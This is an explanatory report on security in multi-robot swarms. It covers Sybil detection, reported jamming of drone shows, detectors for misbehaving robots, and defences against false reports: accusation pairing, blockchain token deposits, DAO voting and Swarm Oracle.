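When two drones had to position themselves near the ground robots, the attack pulled them an average of 3.77 metres from their best positions in an 8-by-10-metre room. With the defence, the average error was 2 centimetres. In a delivery task, a drone without the defence flew about 42 metres to visit every reported robot. The defence cut this to 12 metres, close to the 11 metres needed to visit only the real ones.

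Detection rates like these can greatly reduce an attacker's influence on a vote. An attacker that adds 30 false identities to a group of ten honest robots has 75% of the votes. If 96% of the fakes are detected and 4% of the honest robots are wrongly excluded, an average of 1.2 fakes and 9.6 honest robots remain, and the attacker's share falls to 11%. But the fakes all use the same transmitter, so several might escape detection together.

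Reflections helped the drone tell honest robots from attackers. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, the drone could not distinguish an honest robot from an attacker in almost exactly the same direction, and gave the honest one a low score. The problem disappeared when the two were at least 3 degrees apart, or when the researchers added a reflecting surface. Drones in open air may have fewer reflections to use than drones in a room. Gil and colleagues also assumed that each attacker had only one antenna and that the drones doing the checking were honest.

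Later researchers adapted the idea to other conditions. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) presents a method for robots with a single antenna, using small tags that reflect signals to create distinctive patterns. *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) addresses attackers that work together. In *Crowd Vetting* (2020), robots ask their neighbours to help decide which identities to reject, and use this method to protect a flock tracking a moving object.

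Because of radio noise, such methods can offer only probabilities. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) proposes a different defence against attackers that copy an existing member. All the copies share that member's digital signature, so the network can treat them as a single type however many there are. This gives a guarantee, but only if the network meets certain conditions.

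A captured robot that uses only its own identity would pass all these checks, since its key is valid and its signal comes from a real robot in the position it reports. The other robots would have to check its messages and behaviour to expose it.

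## Have groups of robots been attacked outside the laboratory?

Groups of robots have probably been attacked outside the laboratory, but the clearest cases involve drone shows that follow a script, so they reveal little about decentralised coordination. Organisers or operators blamed deliberate jamming for the failure of two shows in 2018, one in Hong Kong and one in Xi'an, China. Nobody seems to have publicly identified a culprit in either case.

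### Forty-six drones in Victoria Harbour

On Saturday 27 October 2018, 46 of the 100 drones performing at the Hong Kong Wine and Dine Festival came down. South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* put the damage at at least HK$1 million, or about US$127,500. The drones had performed on the Thursday and Friday, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Dozens of Drones Crash after GPS Jammed Causing HK$1M in Damages*.

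Anthony Lau, executive director of the Hong Kong Tourism Board, said the police had spent the night investigating with the board and its contractor. According to Lau, they concluded that nobody had hacked the drones and that somebody had jammed GPS, the satellite signal the drones used to find their position. Jamming deprives drones of information but does not let the attacker control them, as hacking might have.

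The police reached this conclusion within a day, and other explanations remained possible. Rex Ngan, who founded a Hong Kong association for drone professionals, told the South China Morning Post that somebody had probably pointed a powerful device at the drones from the shore. But Unmanned Airspace reported that he also told a broadcaster that interference from mobile phone networks could be the cause. The two successful evenings are evidence against a permanent source of interference, such as nearby buildings, but not against a temporary fault or unusually heavy phone traffic.

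Two days after the show, officials raided two radio dealers suspected of selling jammers. The Hong Kong government's *OFCA clamps down on illegal sale of radio jammers* (2018) attributes the operation to regular market surveillance and does not mention the show. The South China Morning Post editorial *Lessons to be learned from Hong Kong drones fiasco* predicted that the culprits would be hard to find. The operator, SkyMagic, promised more information once the criminal investigation ended, but no detailed technical findings seem to have followed.

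Accounts also differ on how the drones came down. Lau said the drones had technology to return them to their starting point, but that the interference was so strong that many dropped. Ngan said they landed on the water when they detected that the signal had been interrupted. If Ngan was right, the attacker only had to trigger a safety procedure that made the drones land in the harbour.

### Drifting drones in Xi'an

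The Xi'an show had failed six months earlier, on 1 May 2018. The Chinese company EHang had set a world record there on 29 April by flying 1,374 drones at once, but when it repeated the display for the public, some of the drones drifted out of place. Gong's *Why Ehang's record-breaking 1,374-drone show became a disaster?* reports that spectators could not make out the left half of the formation.

EHang apologised five days later and blamed "targeted jamming" by unknown sources. It said data from the 496 affected drones, about 36% of the fleet, showed that the devices had worked properly but lost their GPS signal. Some people online suspected a competitor, but nobody offered proof.

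The drones' behaviour fits a loss of signal. As Gong explains, a drone without GPS typically tries to stay where it is, drifts with the wind, and eventually comes down if the signal does not return. Trouble on one side of the formation also suggests a local source of interference, though not necessarily a hostile one. Quartz reported that the operator had warned before the show that spectators' mobile devices could push drones out of formation. EHang also had a commercial interest in blaming an outsider, so its statement is weaker evidence than an independent investigation would be.

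### Accidents that look like attacks

Many drones falling at once is strong evidence of a shared cause. If each of the 100 drones in Hong Kong had independently had a 10% chance of failing, the probability of losing 46 or more would have been less than one in a billion billion. The shared cause could be a jammer, but it could also be weather, a software error or a natural radio disturbance.

In Sydney, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down around Cockle Bay on 25 May 2026, during the Vivid Sydney festival. SkyMagic, again the operator, said an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" had made the drones' positions less accurate, which caused some to start emergency landings (Nelson, 2026, *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*). Most fell into the water, but six landed on boardwalks and a bridge (Cove, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*).

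The head of Destination NSW, the state tourism agency, said there had been no deliberate interference, according to Man of Many. This denial came early, as the accusation in Hong Kong had. At the end of May, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau was still collecting evidence. It had recorded the event as an accident with no injuries and expected to finish its report in the last quarter of the year (ATSB, 2026). Until investigators publish a cause, the Sydney event is best treated as an accident, though with less certainty than the cases below.

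Natural interference can be just as disruptive. Hong Kong cancelled government drone shows on 30 September and 1 October 2024 because solar activity had disturbed the upper atmosphere and weakened satellite reception over Victoria Harbour. The operators had run tests and rehearsals, including on the day, but the Hong Kong government's *LCQ10* explains that nobody can predict exactly when and where such disturbances will occur. The city's communications regulator generally monitors the radio spectrum at government shows, which can help to find a harmful transmitter. Without such measurements, it may be difficult to tell afterwards whether a jammer or an atmospheric disturbance caused the interference.

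The next table keeps the suspected attacks apart from the other failures.

| Show | Drones affected | Reported cause | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, May 2018 | 496 of 1,374 | Jamming, according to the operator | Suspected attack |
| Hong Kong, October 2018 | 46 of 100 | Jamming, according to the organisers and, they said, the police | Probable attack |
| Melbourne, 2023 | 427 | Strong wind, according to the official investigation | Accident |
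| Hong Kong, September and October 2024 | Two shows cancelled | Disturbance in the upper atmosphere | Natural event |
| Orlando, December 2024 | Several fell into the crowd | Failed data transfer and misaligned positions | Accident |
| Sydney, May 2026 | 89 of about 1,000 | Change in radio conditions, according to the operator | Apparent accident, under investigation as of May 2026 |

The consequences for spectators were worst in Orlando, where a seven-year-old boy needed emergency surgery. DroneXL (2026) reports that US investigators traced the failure to the data and position errors. In Melbourne, the pilot in command did not know that the control software could display the wind speed affecting the drones. A central view of the fleet therefore helps only if the person in charge knows what to look for.

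### Who was coordinating the drones?

Drone shows are usually planned centrally, although they look like swarms and news reports often call them that. Software plans every drone's path in advance, and each drone uses its own position to keep to that path. In October 2025, a Shenzhen company flew 15,947 drones from a single computer, a world record according to Shenzhen Government Online (2025). Somebody designs the picture that the drones form, so it is not emergent behaviour.

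This limits what the two suspected attacks can show. Yao and colleagues cite the Hong Kong crash as a real example of an attack on GPS, but the drones in their simulations steer by each other's positions, so one drone's error can make another crash. In a scripted show, a drone that goes off course normally affects the others only if it gets in their way. Nothing in the reports from Hong Kong or Xi'an suggests that an error spread from drone to drone.

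The incidents do provide evidence that drones that all need the same satellite signal can lose it together, a weakness that scripted fleets and swarms can share. A swarm could stay together without that signal if its robots measured the distance to their neighbours directly, but if they exchanged satellite positions instead, it could not rely on those positions, however many members it had.

In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), two academics argue that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and pay much less attention to what an aircraft does after one. They argue that choosing a safe place to land is part of normal safe operation for an autonomous aircraft. Landing at once may protect people if the drones are over an empty stretch of water, but it also ends the show, which is what someone jamming the drones wants.

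### What kind of attack was it?

If somebody did jam the shows in Hong Kong and Xi'an, both were denial-of-service attacks on communication by an external adversary, counting satellite signals as communication. The attacker would not have needed membership of the swarm, keys or knowledge of the choreography.

Gong describes a jammer as a device that "shouts wrong positions", but sending false positions is spoofing. EHang said only that its drones did not know where they were, which suggests that the signal was missing rather than false. Neither case provides evidence that an attacker steered the drones, gave them a new goal, placed a hostile drone among them or put obstacles in their way.

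### Military drones and the missing evidence on infiltration

Military drones face electronic attack much more often than drone shows do. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio and satellite signals that drones use, and send fake satellite signals that give drones a false position. Both also control some drones through a trailing fibre-optic cable, because radio interference cannot block commands sent that way.

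However, many of these drones each have their own human pilot. If jamming brings down ten of them, it has cut ten separate connections, which doesn't show how false information would spread through a swarm. Losing satellite positioning can also send several drones off their preset routes without any drone influencing another.

A military drone group called a swarm may not be decentralised. When one operator launches many drones together, a computer on the ground may direct them all, each may follow its own preset route, or the drones may divide up the work among themselves. Only the last of these resembles the swarms in this field's experiments, and even then a human may choose the targets or approve each step. A useful test is whether the drones can still coordinate after losing contact with their operator and any central computer, which a demonstration cannot show if that contact is maintained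 throughout.

There appears to be no public record of anyone infiltrating a working decentralised swarm, civilian or military, with a hostile member. Researchers have taken over individual commercial robots, but that is only the first step of such an attack.

This absence of cases is only weak evidence that swarms are safe. If an army lost drones to an infiltrator, it would have good reason to hide the weakness, as the attacker would to hide the method. The army might also mistake a captured drone's false reports for a sensor fault. And if few fully decentralised swarms are in use, attackers have had few opportunities to infiltrate one. Because of secrecy, outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is correct or estimate how often such attacks succeed.

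## Why is it hard for a swarm to notice an attack?

No robot in a swarm sees the whole group, and the behaviour it sees varies by design, so an attack can succeed while everything around each robot looks normal. Researchers have built detectors that find most misbehaving robots in tests. But when only a few robots are compromised, even an accurate detector can flag more uncompromised robots than compromised ones.

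### Small views of a changing group

Suppose an intruder has driven the robots out of the middle of an area they are guarding. A robot beside the gap senses neighbours on one side and empty ground on the other, just as a robot at the swarm's outer edge does. To tell the gap from the outer edge, it would need to know where distant robots are, and that information reaches it late, through other robots.

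False messages are also hard to detect. In Sargeant's models, a robot acts on any bearing that is a whole number from 0 to 359 and discards anything else as noise on the link, so a false bearing in the right format goes undetected.

Normal behaviour also varies a great deal, because designers often build randomness into robots' movements and honest robots respond to the terrain and to each other. In the mine-clearing simulations, the whole swarm started from a single point, so many robots mistook the crowd for a sign of a false mine just after their release, before they had found anything.

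Chen and Ng argue that a swarm should not police erratic behaviour too strictly, because some of it may be emergent. A forager that abandons a crowded trail, for example, may look faulty to its neighbours but find the next source of food. Chen and Ng therefore want designers to be able to adjust how strict the policing is.

The robot that visibly goes wrong may not be the one causing the disruption. In the drone simulations by Yao and colleagues, the drone that crashed was not the one with the false position. Similarly, when a malicious robot leads searchers away from a target, it and its followers all travel unusually far in a straight line, so their paths alone do not show which of them is malicious.

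Faults can look like attacks because a broken robot and a hijacked one may send the same false report. The swarm may be able to ignore such a robot without knowing the cause. But an attacker, unlike a fault, can change the robot's behaviour to avoid detection, so a detector that works on faults may fail against an attacker.

Finally, when robots share their suspicions, a hostile robot can lie about its own. With the signed records that Chen and Ng propose, it can't invent a meeting with an honest robot, because it lacks that robot's signature. But it can leave out real meetings to make an honest robot seem to have disappeared. In Chen and Ng's calculations for 25 robots, leaving out meetings had no effect even when a third of the swarm did it, because enough other robots had recorded meetings with the victim.

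Hostile robots can also vouch for each other. Chen and Ng suggest treating two robots as suspicious if they report meeting too often, but honest pairs can also meet often by chance. If any two robots have a 33% chance of meeting in a given period, an honest pair has a 3.6% chance of meeting in three periods in a row. A swarm of 25 honest robots has 300 pairs, so about 11 of them would do so.

### Known signs of misconduct, or departures from normal

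Engineers protect ordinary computer networks with intrusion detection systems, which watch for activity that should not be happening. Signature-based detection looks for known signs of misconduct, so it misses attacks that nobody has described in advance. Anomaly-based detection builds a profile of normal activity and reports departures from it, so it can find new attacks but may also flag legitimate behaviour that is unusual.

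Sargeant rejects anomaly detection for swarms. It relies on a profile of normal behaviour, which takes time to build and may not fit the next mission, because no two deployments have the same starting positions and surroundings. In an office network, managers can rebuild the profile when the network changes, and analysts can examine doubtful alarms. A swarm has no such help after its release. Its robots could try to build a profile together, but each would see only part of the group, their versions would be hard to keep consistent, and robots that joined later would not have an accurate one.

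Sargeant acknowledges that signatures also have drawbacks. The owner has to load them before releasing the robots and recover the robots to update them, so an attacker who works out how to avoid the signatures has an advantage until the next update. Laing and colleagues argued earlier that neither kind of detection suits swarms.

The two kinds are also less distinct in Sargeant's work than the names suggest. The general rule is to raise an alarm if

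*x* < *x*ₘᵢₙ or *x* > *x*ₘₐₓ

where *x* is something a robot can observe, such as how far another robot has travelled in a straight line. Sargeant calls such limits signatures, but they describe what honest robots do, not what any particular attack looks like. They could equally count as a simple form of anomaly detection. Sargeant's objection is therefore really to learned profiles of a swarm's behaviour, and not to every comparison with what is normal.

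### Guard robots that look for odd movement

Sargeant tested this approach in the search simulations with a separate group of one to ten guard robots, which moved among the swarm. Guards could have better sensors and a longer range than the robots they protect, so a few could cover a large area.

One test looked for robots that travelled too far in a straight line, since honest ones change direction at random after a limited distance. The guard used only its own path for this test. It followed the best directions it heard, as a searcher would, and recorded how far it had gone without turning by more than about 3 degrees. If it went beyond the limit, it concluded that it had been following a malicious robot and removed every robot in an area ahead of it.

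The guards eventually found all the malicious robots, but they also removed honest ones that happened to be in the way. Sargeant then had them remove only the furthest robot in that area. This hardly changed the number of false positives, because an honest robot could still wander into the area at the wrong moment.

Another test looked for robots that stood still. Suppose a guard sees a robot at distance *b*, then moves a distance *c* in a direction that differs from the robot's by an angle *A*. If the robot has not moved, its new distance from the guard must be

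*a* = √(*b*² + *c*² − 2*bc* cos *A*)

The guard also calculates the new bearing. If it finds a robot in the predicted position, it assumes the robot is stationary and malicious, and removes it.

This test typically flagged about half of the honest robots as malicious, however many guards or malicious robots there were. In a group of 100 honest robots and eight malicious ones, the guards would remove about 50 honest robots to catch eight malicious ones. Sargeant was not concerned, because the aim was to show that guards could work by observing others, and better tolerances might have reduced the errors. But no owner of a real swarm would accept such losses.

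Even so, guards using both tests were very effective against the attack in which a malicious robot leads searchers away from the target and stops at a wall. In open space with 90 helpers and ten malicious robots, adding guards raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Across Sargeant's 3,600 results for open space, which covered different numbers of robots and starting distances, the success rate was 100% in 2,281 and below 75% in only 21. The lowest was 56%, with ten helpers, ten malicious robots and one guard.

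The searches could succeed despite the false positives because they did not need every helper, but when a search started with few helpers, the guards sometimes removed all of them. Sargeant had also programmed the guards never to remove the searcher or the target. A real guard would need a reliable way to recognise both, especially the target, which stands still and would otherwise look malicious.

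The guards also had to receive the false directions to notice an attack. In some runs with few helpers, the guards gathered at the real target and stayed there while the searcher was stuck beside a malicious robot elsewhere. No chain of helpers connected the two places, so the false directions never reached the guards.

### Comparing robots with their neighbours

A swarm does not need a stored profile if its robots can learn what is normal while they work. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis tested this idea with 20 simulated robots in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (2017). Each robot uses six yes-or-no features to describe every neighbour it can observe. These record whether the neighbour has other robots very close to it, whether it has others slightly further away, whether it is moving, whether it changes direction, whether it does so in company, and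 whether it does so when alone.

Neighbouring robots share these descriptions and adopt the majority's answer for each feature. Each robot then runs a model, based on the immune system, that tolerates common combinations of features and rejects rare ones. After nine seconds of these judgements, the robots vote on whether each neighbour is behaving normally, then repeat the process. What counts as normal can therefore change with the task.

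One robot in each run had a faulty sensor or motor. The table shows what share of the time, on average, the swarm identified it.

| Fault | Whole swarm doing one simple task | Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Failed motors, or proximity sensors giving maximum or random readings | 89% | 84%, including sensors stuck at zero |
| Proximity sensors stuck at zero | 55% | Included above |
| Wrong readings of neighbours' distance and direction | 32% | 1% |

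The low figures are partly harmless. Foraging robots did not use the distance and direction sensor while searching or returning to the nest, so the fault did not affect their movements. In other cases, neighbours hid the fault by moving out of the faulty robot's way. But a hijacked robot that does its job while recording what it sees would be just as invisible. *Resilient robot teams* (2022) lists cryptographic authentication as one way to detect faults in team members. This can expose some attacks that don't change a robot's behaviour, but not a captured robot with valid keys.

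When no robot was faulty, the swarm correctly classified its members as normal 97% to 99% of the time. The worst errors occurred in two flocking runs, when the swarm flagged between one and five robots that took 40 to 120 seconds to find the flock. These robots were behaving differently from the rest without being faulty, which is the kind of case that worries Chen and Ng. When the researchers removed all the food from the foraging area, false positives rose to about 3% while the robots adapted.

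The method also works outside simulation. Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) report in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* that seven robots reliably detected hardware faults in each other during three tasks, even when the swarm changed its behaviour. Sargeant's case against anomaly detection is therefore too broad, at least for faults.

Neither study included attackers. Three of the six features depend partly on how sharply a robot reports that it is turning, which a hostile robot could falsify. Robots also accept the result of a vote from a neighbour, and the published algorithm does not check that the vote took place. A single hostile robot could presumably announce, falsely, that the others had judged an honest robot to be abnormal. The method also treats rare behaviour as suspicious, so an honest robot surrounded by hostile ones would look suspicious itself.

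In *SyncSBC* (2026), each robot estimates how likely it is to be anomalous by comparing its own view of what the swarm is doing with signals from the others. In one test, a robot stopped while the others dispersed, and its anomaly score rose. In another, two robots with different control software from the rest had consistently high scores. The score could help an honest robot discover that it is broken, but a hostile robot could report a low one.

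### Intruders that report their positions truthfully

In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) studied antagonists, hostile robots that do harm mainly through movement, in a swarm that monitors an area. Each robot is responsible for the points closer to it than to any other robot, and repeatedly moves towards the centre of that region. All robots broadcast their positions every three seconds.

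An antagonist that wants to hide something moves towards it. The other robots recalculate their regions and move away, leaving the antagonist to watch that spot. The antagonist usually benefits from reporting its position correctly, because the reported position makes the others leave.

No fixed limit on speed or distance would expose an attack, because a movement that is normal in one arrangement of robots may be odd in another. Wenger and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on simulations of honest robots to estimate how likely a movement is, given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. The network needs no examples of attacks. Wenger and colleagues argue that an antagonist could easily evade a detector that looks only for predefined kinds of misbehaviour.

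Their most reliable rule flags a robot if its movements are too unlikely on average:

(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) < *h*

Here *T* is the number of movements so far, *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the estimated likelihood of movement *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ, and *h* is the threshold.

The researchers tested five attack strategies. One antagonist went straight to its goal, and another behaved normally at first and then moved towards it in small steps. Two more followed the usual rule but gave extra weight to points near their goal, one more aggressively than the other. The last also went straight to its goal but, until it arrived, reported the positions an honest robot would have had. In simulations with 3 to 20 robots, the detector caught at least 80% of each type, with a false-positive rate below 5%. It performed slightly worse in 206 runs with three to five real robots.

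The antagonist that falsified its position gave itself away when it switched to reporting its true position and seemed to jump. In the small area available for the real robots, the jump was sometimes too short for the detector to notice. Averaging also lets an antagonist offset suspicious movements by behaving normally afterwards. An antagonist that happened to start in a good position could keep control of its goal while moving almost like an honest robot.

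### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with few false positives can still produce mostly false alarms if there are few compromised robots to find. Suppose that 3 of 100 robots are compromised, and that a detector flags 95% of compromised robots and 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 compromised robots and 97 × 0.05 = 4.85 honest ones. The share of flagged robots that really are compromised is

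2.85 / (2.85 + 4.85) ≈ 37%

The false-positive rate matters more here than the detection rate. Even if the detector caught all three compromised robots, the share would rise only to 38%. In the next table, the detection rate stays at 95% and the false-positive rate varies.

| False-positive rate | Honest robots flagged, on average | Share of flagged robots that are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.85 | 37% |
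| 1% | 0.97 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 97% |

A stricter detection threshold usually lets more attackers go unnoticed. When Wenger and colleagues lowered the permitted false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, the gap between the simulated and real-robot results widened.

Repeated checks make the problem much worse if one alarm is enough to condemn a robot. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest robot, the probability that at least one of 50 independent checks does so is

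1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

About 90 of the 97 honest robots would then be under suspicion, along with the three compromised ones. Wenger and colleagues found the same weakness in a rule that flagged a robot after a single unlikely movement, so they dropped the rule.

Requiring several alarms greatly reduces the risk of condemning an honest robot. If the swarm condemns a robot only after ten alarms in 50 checks, an honest robot has less than a 0.02% chance of being condemned. But an attacker that misbehaves during only five of the 50 checks would escape about 94% of the time, and it may need only one well-timed lie to disrupt the swarm.

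The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, but they often are not. A robot that has lost its flock will look odd in every check until it finds the others. Asking more neighbours does not help if they all see the same odd behaviour.

### What a central observer would add

An observer with a view of the whole swarm could see a gap in the middle of a guarded area, or work out which robot in a line of followers turned first. It could also build a profile from all the robots' behaviour, update the attack signatures during a mission and ask a human analyst to examine doubtful alarms. If it had its own cameras, it could check the positions that robots reported and would quickly expose an antagonist that lied about its own.

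Without independent sensors, the observer would still depend on the robots' reports. Even with them, it would have to distinguish an attack from a fault or an unusual but useful action. The 37% figure would be the same for a central detector with the same error rates.

In experiments by Wenger and colleagues, every robot received the position of every other, which is far more than most swarm robots would know. Even with this wide view and only one antagonist in each run, the detector missed up to a fifth of some types of antagonist.

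## Can a swarm expel compromised robots and recover by itself?

In experiments, swarms have managed without outside help to stop compromised robots from influencing shared decisions with false information, usually when those robots were a minority. But blocking them does not always repair the harm already done, and the methods tested so far can also block uncompromised robots.

Nobody in a swarm has the authority to cancel a compromised robot's credentials, disconnect it and restore the damaged files from a backup, as the administrator of an office network can with a hijacked computer. The robots have to agree among themselves which member to exclude, although each has seen different evidence and the suspect can take part in the decision. Until the decision has reached every robot, some still trust a member that others have excluded. The swarm also has no backup, because no robot holds an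 earlier record of the swarm's state that all the others have reason to trust.

Swarms usually exclude a robot only by ignoring its messages. The robot is still physically present, so it can crowd its neighbours or block a corridor. Wardega and colleagues cite an earlier proposal in which patrol robots surround a misbehaving member and get in its way, but most research on expulsion deals only with the information robots exchange.

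### Accusations that also block the accuser

In the accusation protocol that Wardega and colleagues propose, a robot that observes misbehaviour signs an accusation and sends it to its neighbours, which pass it on. Hostile robots can also make accusations, so if one accusation were enough to block a robot, a single hostile robot could have the whole swarm blocked.

The protocol avoids this by assuming that honest robots never accuse each other. If robot A accuses robot B, at least one of them must be hostile, because either the accusation is true or A is lying. Each robot forms as many pairs of accuser and accused as it can from the accusations it has received, with no robot in more than one pair. It then blocks both members of each pair. Every pair contains at least one hostile robot, so the protocol never blocks more honest robots than hostile ones. A hostile robot that accuses fifty honest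 robots can get only one of them blocked.

Wardega and colleagues give an example with seven robots following a moving target. Robots 1 and 6 report false positions. Robot 0 goes to the place that robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses it, and robot 5 does the same with robot 6. Robot 3 sees the real target and accuses both robots 1 and 6. At most two pairs of accuser and accused can be formed without using a robot twice, and the robots choose 0 with 1 and 3 with 6. They all make the same choice because they run the same algorithm on the same accusations. From then on, they trust only the observations of robots 2, 4 and 5. Robots 0 and 3 still follow the target and pass on messages, but the others ignore robot 3's sightings even though it had found the target.

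A swarm can block every hostile robot only if every group of hostile robots has at least as many honest accusers as members. This is impossible if most of the swarm is hostile. If exactly half is hostile, blocking all the hostile robots also blocks every honest robot.

In a simulation with 200 honest and 100 hostile robots, the honest robots had blocked all the hostile ones after a few hundred time steps, and then tracked the target with almost no error. Under the pairing rule, they must also have blocked 100 honest robots. The W-MSR filter did worse on the same task. When it was set to tolerate 100 hostile robots, information about the target could not spread, and when it was set to tolerate 15, the hostile robots never lost their influence.

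The protocol does not prevent harm while accusations are still spreading. In a second test, 100 honest robots had to synchronise their clocks despite interference from 45 hostile robots. The hostile robots' false times pushed the clocks ahead by 1,000 time steps until the blocking was complete, after about 400 steps.

The protocol also needs a central authority to issue identities before deployment, a fixed membership, and a network in which accusations reach every honest robot even if hostile ones refuse to forward them. The hardest condition to meet is that honest robots never make false accusations. In the tracking task, robots accuse others only of physically impossible reports, such as one that would require the target to have exceeded its top speed. Few tasks offer such clear tests, and detectors that judge behaviour often flag honest robots. If one honest robot wrongly accuses another,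 a pair may contain no hostile robot, and the guarantee fails. Wardega and colleagues leave this problem for later work.

### Making robots pay to report

Strobel and colleagues tried to make robots that send false reports run out of tokens. Each robot pays tokens to send a report and gets them back only if the swarm accepts it. This requires a record of token ownership that isn't controlled by any single robot, so the robots maintain a blockchain, a shared ledger made up of blocks of entries. Each block contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would break the link to every later block. Every robot keeps a copy of the ledger, which also contains a program called a smart contract. The robots all run this program on the same entries, so they get the same result.

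The robots had to estimate what share of a floor was white, under these rules:

1. A robot deposits 40 tokens with each report.
2. When there are as many reports as robots, the contract discards those too far from the swarm's current estimate. The average of the rest becomes the new estimate. The first round has no earlier estimate to compare with, so every report counts.
3. Robots with accepted reports get their deposits back and share the deposits of the rejected ones.

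If 16 robots report and the contract rejects three of the reports, the other 13 robots each gain about 9.2 tokens. Every robot also receives 20 free tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This income lets all the robots start reporting, but it soon becomes too infrequent to keep a lying robot reporting. In ten-hour simulations, the average liar sent about five reports in the first hour, one in the second and hardly any after that.

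In the main experiment, up to nine of 24 robots always reported that the floor had no white tiles, when the true share was 25%. If the honest robots had all measured the floor perfectly, plain averaging would have given

(15 × 25% + 9 × 0%) / 24 ≈ 15.6%

This is an error of about 9.4 percentage points. With the token economy, the median error stayed below 2.2 points in five runs with real robots and in 20 simulations. The swarm took longer to settle on an estimate when it contained more liars, because fewer reports were usable. Liars that sent random values did no more harm than those that always reported zero.

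Strobel and colleagues state that the contract rejected reports more than 20 percentage points from the current estimate, but Zakir and colleagues, who reuse the method, give the limit as 10 points. The lower limit fits the results better. If the first average is 15.6%, a contract with a 20-point limit would keep accepting false reports of 0% and refunding the liar. With a 10-point limit, it would reject those reports and narrowly accept honest ones of 25%.

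Honest robots can lose tokens too. In one run, two of them earned much less than the others because they sent inaccurate estimates before they had sampled enough of the floor.

### Lies just inside the limit

Anyone who can read the contract can see how far a false report can be from the average and still be accepted. Zakir and colleagues simulated "smart" liars that report a value 9 points below the swarm's current average, just inside the limit of 10, and add a little random noise so that their reports are not identical. The contract accepts these reports and returns the deposits, so the liars never run out of tokens.

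A simple calculation shows how far such liars can shift the estimate. Suppose that honest robots always report 25%, and that a share *p* of all reports comes from liars. If the contract accepts everything, the estimate *m* settles where

*m* = (1 − *p*) × 25 + *p*(*m* − 9)

which gives

*m* = 25 − 9*p*/(1 − *p*)

If a third of the reports are false, the estimate settles at 20.5%, and if half are false, at 16%. Once the share of false reports passes about 53%, the honest reports differ from the estimate by more than 10 percentage points, so the contract rejects them and the estimate falls to zero.

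Strobel and colleagues had foreseen this kind of attack. They expected it to do limited damage as long as liars were a minority, and suggested that robots first submit a hash of their estimate and reveal the number later, so that no robot could adapt its report to the others. But this would not stop these liars, because they only need the average from the previous round, which is public.

### Voting robots out of an open swarm

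Zakir and colleagues replace the public limit with private judgements and a vote. Each robot can use its own method to identify suspects and keep that method secret, so a lying robot has no published limit to stay within. The smart contract only counts the votes. Blockchain developers call such a system a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO).

In the experiments, each robot examined the other robots' recent reports about every eight minutes. Honest robots first looked for three or more nearly identical estimates, which could indicate collusion. If they found none, they looked for estimates unusually far from the average. Hostile robots instead accused robots whose estimates were close to the average. A vote started once half of the swarm, and at least five robots, had proposed one. Each voter then submitted a list of suspects, and the contract removed any robot that appeared on at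 least half of the lists and received at least five votes.

The original members could vote from the start, but newcomers first had to serve a probation. Zakir and colleagues compared probations of one and ten valid reports. They ran three tests, each starting with 12 robots, and repeated each test ten times in simulation for each setting.

| Test | Hostile robots at the start | Who joined later |
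|---|---|---|
| Existing attackers | 4 | Three robots for each one removed, each with a 50% chance of being hostile |
| Takeover | 0 | Two hostile robots for each one removed, and others at set times |
| Growth | 0 | Two robots for each one removed, and others at set times, each with a 50% chance of being hostile |

The longer probation worked better in all three tests. The difference was greatest in the takeover test, where newcomers that could vote after one report soon voted out the original honest robots, and the hostile share reached 100% in some cases. With the longer probation, the hostile share still rose as high as 80%, but then fell below a third.

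That recovery was easier because no hostile robots joined in the last 15 minutes of each one-hour run. Before then, two hostile robots joined after every removal, so removing a hostile robot left the swarm with one more than before, and wrongly removing an honest robot left it with two more. Zakir and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if robots join no faster than the swarm can remove the hostile ones. They link admissions to removals partly to limit Sybil attacks, but somebody still has to choose a safe admission rate without knowing how many applicants are hostile.

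Smart liars were harder to remove than those that always reported zero. In the first test, they still made up about a third of the swarm, and the error stayed within 5 points, close to the 4.5 that the formula predicts. In the growth test with the longer probation, the swarm removed nearly all of them and ended up almost twice its original size.

It also removed many honest robots. As honest robots converge on the right answer, their estimates become more alike, so the test for collusion can wrongly flag them as colluding. The clustered tiles caused the opposite problem by making some honest robots look like outliers.

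All the honest robots also formed their private judgements by the same method, so an attacker who captured one could learn how the rest would vote. Zakir and colleagues argue that a DAO can catch a robot that behaves well until it is trusted, because it can consider the robot's full history, but the version they tested used only recent reports. They also ran the takeover test on physical robots, once for each of the four combinations of liar and probation, and the changes in swarm size broadly matched the simulations.

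### Four attacks on Swarm Oracle

*Swarm Oracle* describes a swarm that reduces a suspect robot's influence instead of expelling it, because detectors make mistakes and a robot that was only temporarily faulty can earn back its reputation. The robots belong to different owners and supply information to outside users. In the experiments, 12 robots had to agree on the colour of the one landmark marked as valuable. It was red, and the other two landmarks were green and blue.

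Robots deposit reputation tokens with each report, and reports from robots with more tokens count for more. The swarm decides once robots holding two thirds of all tokens have reported on the same proposal. If attackers hold less than a third of the tokens, they cannot form a majority within that group. They also cannot block a decision by staying silent, because the honest robots hold the required two thirds. Robots on the losing side forfeit their deposits to the winners. The winners also receive newly created tokens, which reduces the influence of robots that never report.

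The table shows what the attackers did and how each attack affected the swarm.

| Attack | What the attackers did | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Reported that green and blue were valuable and red was not | Needed more time and more reports |
| Liveness | Did not vote | Needed more time, but no more reports |
| Combined | Voted for green and blue, and ignored red | Needed the most time and reports |
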